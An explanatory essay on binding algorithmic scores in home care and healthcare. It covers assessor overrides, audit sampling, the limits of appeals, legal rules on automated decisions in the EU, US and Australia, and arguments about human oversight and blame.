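Mr H is 81 and scores level 2, which gives him 6 hours. His daughter gets him washed and dressed every morning, and the form correctly records that he has this help. She tells the assessor that she is moving to another city on Monday for a job. The form has no question about whether help will continue. The assessor raises him to level 3, chooses "carer leaving" and writes that his daughter moves on the 14th. He gets 10 hours from that day.

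If the audit selects Mr H, the second assessor finds him without his daughter's help and also chooses level 3. Over the year, assessors give the same reason 70 times, and second assessors agree with most of the overrides that are audited. The designers therefore add a question about whether the help will last another three months. If the question works, overrides for that reason should fall.

If Mr H needed level 4, the assessor could give him level 3 at once and ask a senior colleague to approve level 4. For up to two days, the limit would leave him with five hours a week less help than he needed.

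Mrs J scores level 3, which is right for her. Her son insists that she is getting worse, although she managed every task well during the visit. To avoid an argument, the assessor raises her to level 4, chooses "condition changing" and writes "son reports decline". The software accepts this because it can check that a reason was entered but not whether the reason is good. She now gets five hours a week that she doesn't need, though the one-level limit stopped her from getting 11.

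Whether anyone notices depends on how many overrides the agency audits. Suppose its assessors make 600 overrides a year and it audits one in ten. There is a 90% chance that nobody checks Mrs J's case. A sample of 60 is also too small to judge the policy. If the second assessors agree with 36 of the 60 overrides, or 60%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 72%. If all errors do equal harm, the policy helps only when more than half of overrides are right, so the agency could not be confident that it was helping. Auditing 240 overrides with the same rate of agreement would narrow the interval to about 54% to 66%. The agency should therefore audit four in ten during the first year and fewer once it knows how well assessors use the power.

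It should also make audit visits to some clients whose level nobody changed, because a sample of overrides can't include people like Mr H whose assessors missed the problem or never use the override.

When an audit selects Mrs J's case, the second assessor chooses level 3. The agency leaves her hours alone until her next scheduled review, because taking help away suddenly can do harm, and discusses the case with the first assessor. It does not discipline the first assessor for one honest mistake. If it did, other assessors would soon learn that it is safest never to override the score, and the next client whose daughter moves away would stay at 6 hours.

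## Review, audit and legal duties when the user cannot overrule

When nobody may override a score, people who are scored wrongly need another remedy. The five main substitutes for an override each miss some kinds of error.

| Substitute | What it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting the data | The recorded answers, and someone who knows the true ones | Bad results from accurate answers; facts the form has no question about |
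| Appeal by the patient | The reasons for the result, and time to contest it | Patients who got too little but don't appeal; patients who got too much |
| Audit of a random sample | A second judgement by someone who has not seen the result | Rare faults; mistakes the auditor shares with the score |
| Monitoring by group and outcome | What later happened to patients, and which groups they belong to | Errors in single cases; errors in both directions that cancel out |
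| Suspending the rule | Evidence of a fault, and another way to decide | Faults nobody has noticed |

A correction or an appeal could restore Mrs A's nine hours. An audit would help her only if it happened to include her case, and monitoring mainly helps later clients.

### A correction that took more than two months

Correcting a record should be the simplest remedy, but someone has to be willing to check the record. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025) describes an immigration case in which officials had the right information all along.

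A man living in Australia with his wife and two children applied for a protection visa. The Department of Home Affairs refused, and he appealed to a tribunal. One division set the refusal aside and sent his case back to the department. Three months later another division, which was dealing with his wife's case, noted that it had no jurisdiction over his because the first had already decided it.

The department had recorded only that the second division found it had no jurisdiction. The software therefore processed his case as if he had never made a valid appeal, and in October 2023 it automatically cancelled the bridging visa that let him stay and work while he waited. The cancellation was unlawful because he had made a valid appeal and won it.

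His lawyer sent the department the tribunal's decision and asked for a new bridging visa. The department told him to apply again. It rejected his first application, wrongly saying he had no valid visa application open. It rejected the second because nobody had revoked the cancellation. That was true, but the rejection was unreasonable because the department already had everything it needed to see that the cancellation was unlawful. His employer had suspended him and the family had no income. When he complained, the department replied that a decision could not be reviewed once made, and told him to stop sending new complaints about it. It granted his third application more than two months after the cancellation.

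The entry that caused all this was accurate but incomplete, so an official who checked only whether the tribunal had said "no jurisdiction" would have found nothing wrong. The second rejection shows how an automated error can spread into human decisions. The official reasoned correctly from the cancellation but did not ask whether the cancellation was right.

The Ombudsman made six recommendations, and the department agreed to them all:

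- apologise for the cancellation;
- apologise for the two rejections;
- tell the man how to claim compensation;
- consider any claim quickly;
- review how staff record the decisions of tribunals and courts;
- find out why the correction took so long, and whether the safeguards on automated decisions were sufficient.

He also urged other agencies to be prepared to check an automated result when there is a serious question about it. The case shows that the power to correct a mistake is of little use if staff treat the computer's record as settled, though one case can't show how often such errors occur.

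### Why appeals cannot measure accuracy

Neither the number of appeals nor their success rate gives a system's error rate, though agencies often cite a low number of appeals as a sign that the system works, and critics cite a high success rate as a sign that it doesn't.

Suppose a score determines the outcome of 10,000 cases in a year, 100 people appeal, and reviewers change the outcome for 60 of them. Even if we assume the reviewers are always right, these figures could come from a very good score or a very bad one.

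| | Good score | Bad score |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results | 200 (2%) | 2,000 (20%) |
| Share of people with a wrong result who appeal | 30% | 3% |
| Successful appeals | 60 | 60 |
| Right results | 9,800 | 8,000 |
| Share of people with a right result who appeal | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Failed appeals | 40 | 40 |

In algebra, let e be the share of results that are wrong, a the share of people with a wrong result who appeal, and b the share of people with a right result who appeal. Then:

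successful appeals = 10,000 × e × a

failed appeals = 10,000 × (1 − e) × b

The agency can count both kinds of appeal, but that gives it two equations with three unknowns. It knows only that at least 60 results were wrong and at least 40 were right, so the error rate is between 0.6% and 99.6%. The Australian home-care reviews and the appeals against UnitedHealth have the same problem.

Changes in the appeal success rate over time are just as hard to interpret. If the agency simplifies its appeal form and 200 more people appeal without good grounds, the rate falls from 60% to 20%, even though the score's accuracy has not changed.

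Appeals are more useful as leads for investigating the score. If 25 of 60 successful appellants had the same diagnosis, someone should check how the score treats that diagnosis, including for people who didn't appeal.

### Audits and monitoring

A random audit avoids the main weakness of appeals because the agency chooses whom to check. Suppose second assessors visit 400 of the 10,000 clients, judge their needs without seeing the score, and disagree with it in 40 cases. The estimated error rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 13%. This interval would rule out both the good score and the bad one in the table.

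The same audit gives much less precise error rates for small groups. If one client in 20 has a progressive neurological disease, a random sample of 400 will contain about 20 of them. If the score is wrong for eight of those 20, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from roughly 19% to 64%. The agency can solve this by auditing more people from groups it has reason to worry about. A fault that nobody suspects is harder to plan for. If a coding error affects one client in 1,000, there is a 67% chance that a random sample of 400 will include none of the affected clients.

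Monitoring can cover everyone because it uses records of later outcomes, such as falls, hospital admissions and deaths. Patients with cancer were leaving the UK liver transplant list through death or deterioration more often than others, a pattern that showed up in comparisons between groups but could not have been seen in any single case.

An agency can't compare groups unless it knows who belongs to them, and the law may restrict the collection of data on ethnicity or disability. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment to the AI Act known as the Digital Omnibus, relaxes such restrictions for organisations that use AI systems as well as those that make them. They may process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only exceptionally and where strictly necessary. The EU's lawmakers cited eligibility and risk-scoring tools as an example of where such bias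 can arise.

Differences in outcomes can also have more than one explanation. Suppose that within one home-care class, 24% of clients with dementia move into a nursing home within a year, compared with 12% of the others. People with dementia may get too little help in this class, or their condition may worsen whatever help they get. A better test would compare people with dementia who scored just above and just below a boundary between classes, because they are almost equally independent but get quite different budgets. If those with the larger budget stay at home much longer, the others probably needed more help.

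### Suspending the rule

An agency can stop using a rule once it has good evidence of a fault, but it often has that evidence long before it stops. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, Australian agencies automatically cancelled job seekers' payments between April 2022 and July 2024 without the oversight the law required. Parliament had changed the law, but the agencies had not updated the software to match. The Ombudsman's full report records that officials paused one kind of automatic cancellation, which had affected 45 people, on 24 September 2024.

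Suspension is easiest when the agency can return to an earlier method, as the UK liver service did after using its faulty 2019 update for eight days. A home-care department that has dismissed its experienced assessors may be unable to do this. It could still suspend part of the rule, for example by letting the algorithm raise people's funding but not reduce it. This would cost money and leave new clients unprotected, but nobody would lose existing help because of a formula under investigation.

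It also helps if a department decides before an audit what finding would lead it to suspend reductions. For example, it might commit to suspending them if the audit shows with 95% confidence that more than one result in ten is too low. If the threshold is left until afterwards, the people who would have to admit the fault also decide how much evidence is enough.

### European rules on automated decisions

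Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The right applies whether or not the processing uses AI, so processing based on a table of points also counts.

An agency can't avoid Article 22 simply by having a person operate the scoring system. European data protection authorities advise that human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision. An assessor who collects the answers but has to accept the class would probably not meet this test, so a binding score is the kind of decision that Article 22 covers.

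But Article 22 makes three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards. If the decision uses health data, it also needs either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. An organisation that relies on consent or a contract must let people obtain human intervention and contest the decision. For decisions authorised by law, Article 22 requires only "suitable measures". A European government could therefore make a home-care formula binding by statute, and lawyers would disagree about whether it had to provide human review.

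Many scores are formally not decisions, because someone else makes the final decision. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that rates people's creditworthiness. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA told her the score and explained in general terms how it worked, but said that the weights were a trade secret. It also argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

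The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal. If Article 22 covered only the bank, the woman could have lacked legal protection, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA had not refused the loan.

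After this ruling, companies that sell clinical scores in Europe can't safely rely on the doctor's signature. If a product like NarxCare operated there, a court might treat the score itself as the decision, provided doctors followed it closely enough. The patient would need evidence of how closely doctors follow the score, which the company or the hospital is more likely to have. The judgment concerned contracts, so applying it to treatment decisions is an inference.

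In a second credit case, in February 2025, the court ruled that a company must, when asked, describe the procedure and principles it actually used in a form the person can understand. Handing over a complex formula is not enough. If the company claims a trade secret, a regulator or court weighs that claim against the person's rights. Such an explanation would probably be more useful to Mr B's family than regression equations.

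### What the AI Act asks of an overseer

Article 14 of the AI Act goes further than review after the event. A provider has to design a high-risk system so that the people who oversee it can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
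- stop it safely.

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the official wording of the last four. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to decide eligibility for essential benefits and services, including healthcare, so a trained model that allocated home care would be high-risk. The person who oversees it need not be the assessor who meets the client, so a government could give the power to override the model to a small central team and still argue that it complied.

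These duties do not yet apply. According to the National Law Review, the Digital Omnibus postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use before those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The Commission may limit the oversight duties for some medical products if existing product law protects people at least as well.

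Many binding scores will fall outside the Act. The amended text, published as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines an AI system as one that "infers" from its input how to generate an output. An introductory passage in the Act excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. The invented form that gave Mrs A five hours is such a system. Regression equations fitted to past data, like those used to judge whether Mr B's complications are significant, are harder to classify, and the Commission's guidance on the definition leaves some doubt about simple statistical models.

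A government could therefore avoid the duty to provide an override by using a cruder score. People can inspect a published table more easily than a trained model, which is some reason to treat the two differently. But a table can restrict a user just as much, and Mrs A would still be without her hours even if her score involved no machine inference.

### American rules for insurers

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the US federal agency that runs Medicare, requires private Medicare Advantage plans to judge whether care is necessary from the individual patient's circumstances, including medical history, doctors' recommendations and clinical notes. A physician or other health professional with relevant expertise must review any refusal on medical grounds. Both requirements have applied to coverage since January 2024, regardless of how the insurer's software works.

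In guidance the following month, the agency said that plans may use an algorithm to predict the length of a stay but may not end payment on the prediction alone. The lawsuit against UnitedHealth alleges that nH Predict was used to end payment in this way. The rule governs the reasons for a decision but does not directly address pressure on staff. A case manager with a target could find something in the notes to justify ending care on the predicted day, and the file would then appear to show a decision based on the individual patient.

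California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, applies to the state's health plans and insurers. It covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so a points table qualifies. A tool may not base its conclusion solely on data about groups, and it may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or other competent professional may do that, after considering the patient's own history and what the treating clinician says. State regulators may inspect the tools, and insurers must periodically review their accuracy and outcomes.

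California, then, does not allow private insurers to let a score make a binding refusal on medical grounds. But the professional may still go along with a score that is wrong. The bill also leaves out two groups prominent in disputes over scores. It would probably not help Medicare Advantage patients like Gene Lokken, because federal law displaces most state regulation of those plans, and it does not regulate state agencies that set people's hours of home care.

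### Whether a clinician can review the recommendation

Software that supports clinical decisions must meet four criteria to avoid FDA regulation as a medical device. The fourth is that a health professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation instead of relying primarily on it.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software*, final guidance issued in January 2026, recommends giving clinicians four kinds of information so that they can independently review the basis for the software's advice, as the fourth criterion requires. These are the software's purpose and intended patients; the data it needs; a plain account of how the developers built and tested it; and facts about the particular patient, including any missing data. The FDA doesn't insist on the full equations, even for proprietary software. A company might therefore meet the criterion with a score that nobody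 outside the company could recompute.

One example in the guidance is a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases and disclosed its purpose and overall performance, and the doctor has plenty of time. The FDA would still regulate it as a device, because the doctor cannot see which facts it took from the patient's record or which of them influenced the recommendation.

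The FDA also treats software for time-critical decisions as a device, even if the software explains its recommendations, because it assumes that a clinician who has to act at once cannot review the basis for them. One of its examples is software that raises an alarm for sepsis, which would apparently cover alerts like the one Melissa Beebe received. According to Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), the FDA moved this limit from the third criterion to the fourth but still has not explained when a decision is time-critical.

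Software also fails the third criterion if its maker intends it to replace or direct a professional's judgement. A score designed to be binding would therefore normally need FDA oversight. But the test depends on the maker's intentions. If a hospital buys an advisory score and then requires its nurses to obey it, the nurses lose discretion even though the product hasn't changed.

When the FDA regulates a score as a device, the maker has to show that the software is reasonably safe and effective, but the clinician does not gain a right to overrule it. The statute excludes administrative software that determines eligibility for health benefits, so the FDA would have no authority over a score that only sets funding.

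The table shows how each legal rule would treat a binding score made entirely of fixed rules, such as the one used for Mrs A, if the score were used where that legal rule applied.

| Rule | Would it apply? | What it would provide |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, for significant decisions | Safeguards, though a law may permit the binding result |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Probably not, if people wrote every rule | Nothing; for a trained model, an overseer able to override |
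| Medicare Advantage rules | Yes, for private Medicare plans | A decision based on the individual, with expert review of medical refusals |
| California SB 1120 | Yes, for most other insurers in the state | A decision by a licensed professional |
| FDA guidance | Only if the score guides diagnosis or treatment | Possible regulation of the product |

None of them applies to the Australian home-care formula.

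### Green's case against oversight duties

Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022) examines 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict fully automated decisions, others require that staff keep discretion, and the most demanding require "meaningful" human input.

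These policies require the overseer to notice when the algorithm is wrong, leave it alone when it is right, and avoid being swayed by its answer. Green reviews evidence that people generally can't do this reliably, and that explanations don't solve the problem. He argues that the safeguard therefore doesn't work, but a government can still point to it when critics object to a faulty algorithm, which makes the algorithm easier to adopt. The agency and the vendor can also blame the overseer if the algorithm goes wrong.

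Article 14 illustrates his concern. It expects overseers to remain aware of automation bias, yet the AI-trained doctors in Pakistan still reasoned worse when their advice contained errors. Workload adds to the difficulty. Green told the Financial Times that overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule, according to Hindi (2025), in *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*

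Green would move the main burden from the individual to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public would then review the case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

One reply to Green is that people sometimes do catch an algorithm's errors. Hotline staff in Allegheny County investigated many families despite wrongly low scores, apparently because the staff had other information to go on. Green's evidence is about what people usually do, and agencies can create conditions like those in Allegheny County. He could answer that few agencies do, and his proposal would allow human oversight where the agency has shown that it works.

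Oversight may not be what makes a bad algorithm acceptable, since Australia's government adopted its home-care formula after removing the override. If governments will adopt such systems without any human check, abolishing weak checks would leave the systems in place and remove a few corrections. Green's argument doesn't support a binding score, because he objects to relying on a safeguard that doesn't work, and a ban on overrides removes that safeguard without replacing it.

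Institutional review could also become a formality. In Arkansas, public approval would have revealed the missing diabetes code only if someone had tested the software.

Perhaps the best response is to test oversight as one would test the score. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) compares two methods. A checklist is cheap, but it can confirm only that an override and written instructions exist and that staff were trained. An experiment with real users and deliberately wrong results shows whether they catch the errors, but it is expensive, and its findings may change when the workload or software changes. If a score determines people's care, an agency that can't afford the experiment has little basis for telling the public that human oversight protects them.

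### Blame without control

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the person nearest to it can take the blame despite having had little control over what happened. This protects the reputation of the system and its designers, much as the crumple zone of a car protects the people inside during a crash.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The valve's light had gone out, which showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it, but the operators took this to mean that the valve was closed. Much of the early blame fell on the operators, although other people had designed the misleading panel.

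An assessor who uses a binding score is in a similar position. The assessor's name is on the assessment, and the family rings the assessor when the class is too low. Because the assessor enters the data, officials can blame almost any bad result on those entries, much as Australia's aged care minister did when defending the algorithm. Sharp thresholds make this easier, because anyone looking back at a bad outcome can often find a single point that the assessor might reasonably have scored differently.

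Oversight duties can add to the overseer's legal risk. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article on Article 14 from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, notes that if a system causes harm, how far the overseer followed the instructions will matter. This is fair if the instructions are realistic. If they tell a nurse to check every alert and she gets 60 in a shift, she will have broken them before any harm occurs.

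A score that is openly binding may protect its users better than one that is officially advisory but binding in practice. If everyone knows the assessor could not change the class, complaints should go to the department. The case managers who used nH Predict were more exposed to blame because they were officially free to support a longer stay. If a patient went home too early, the record would show that a case manager had agreed.

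Elish's idea can also excuse too much. RaDonda Vaught's hospital may have made cabinet overrides routine, but she could still have read the label on the vial. People should answer for what they could see and change. For Mrs A's assessor, that includes asking about other falls, but not the decision that 6 points bring nine fewer hours than 8. Someone else should be named as responsible for that decision.
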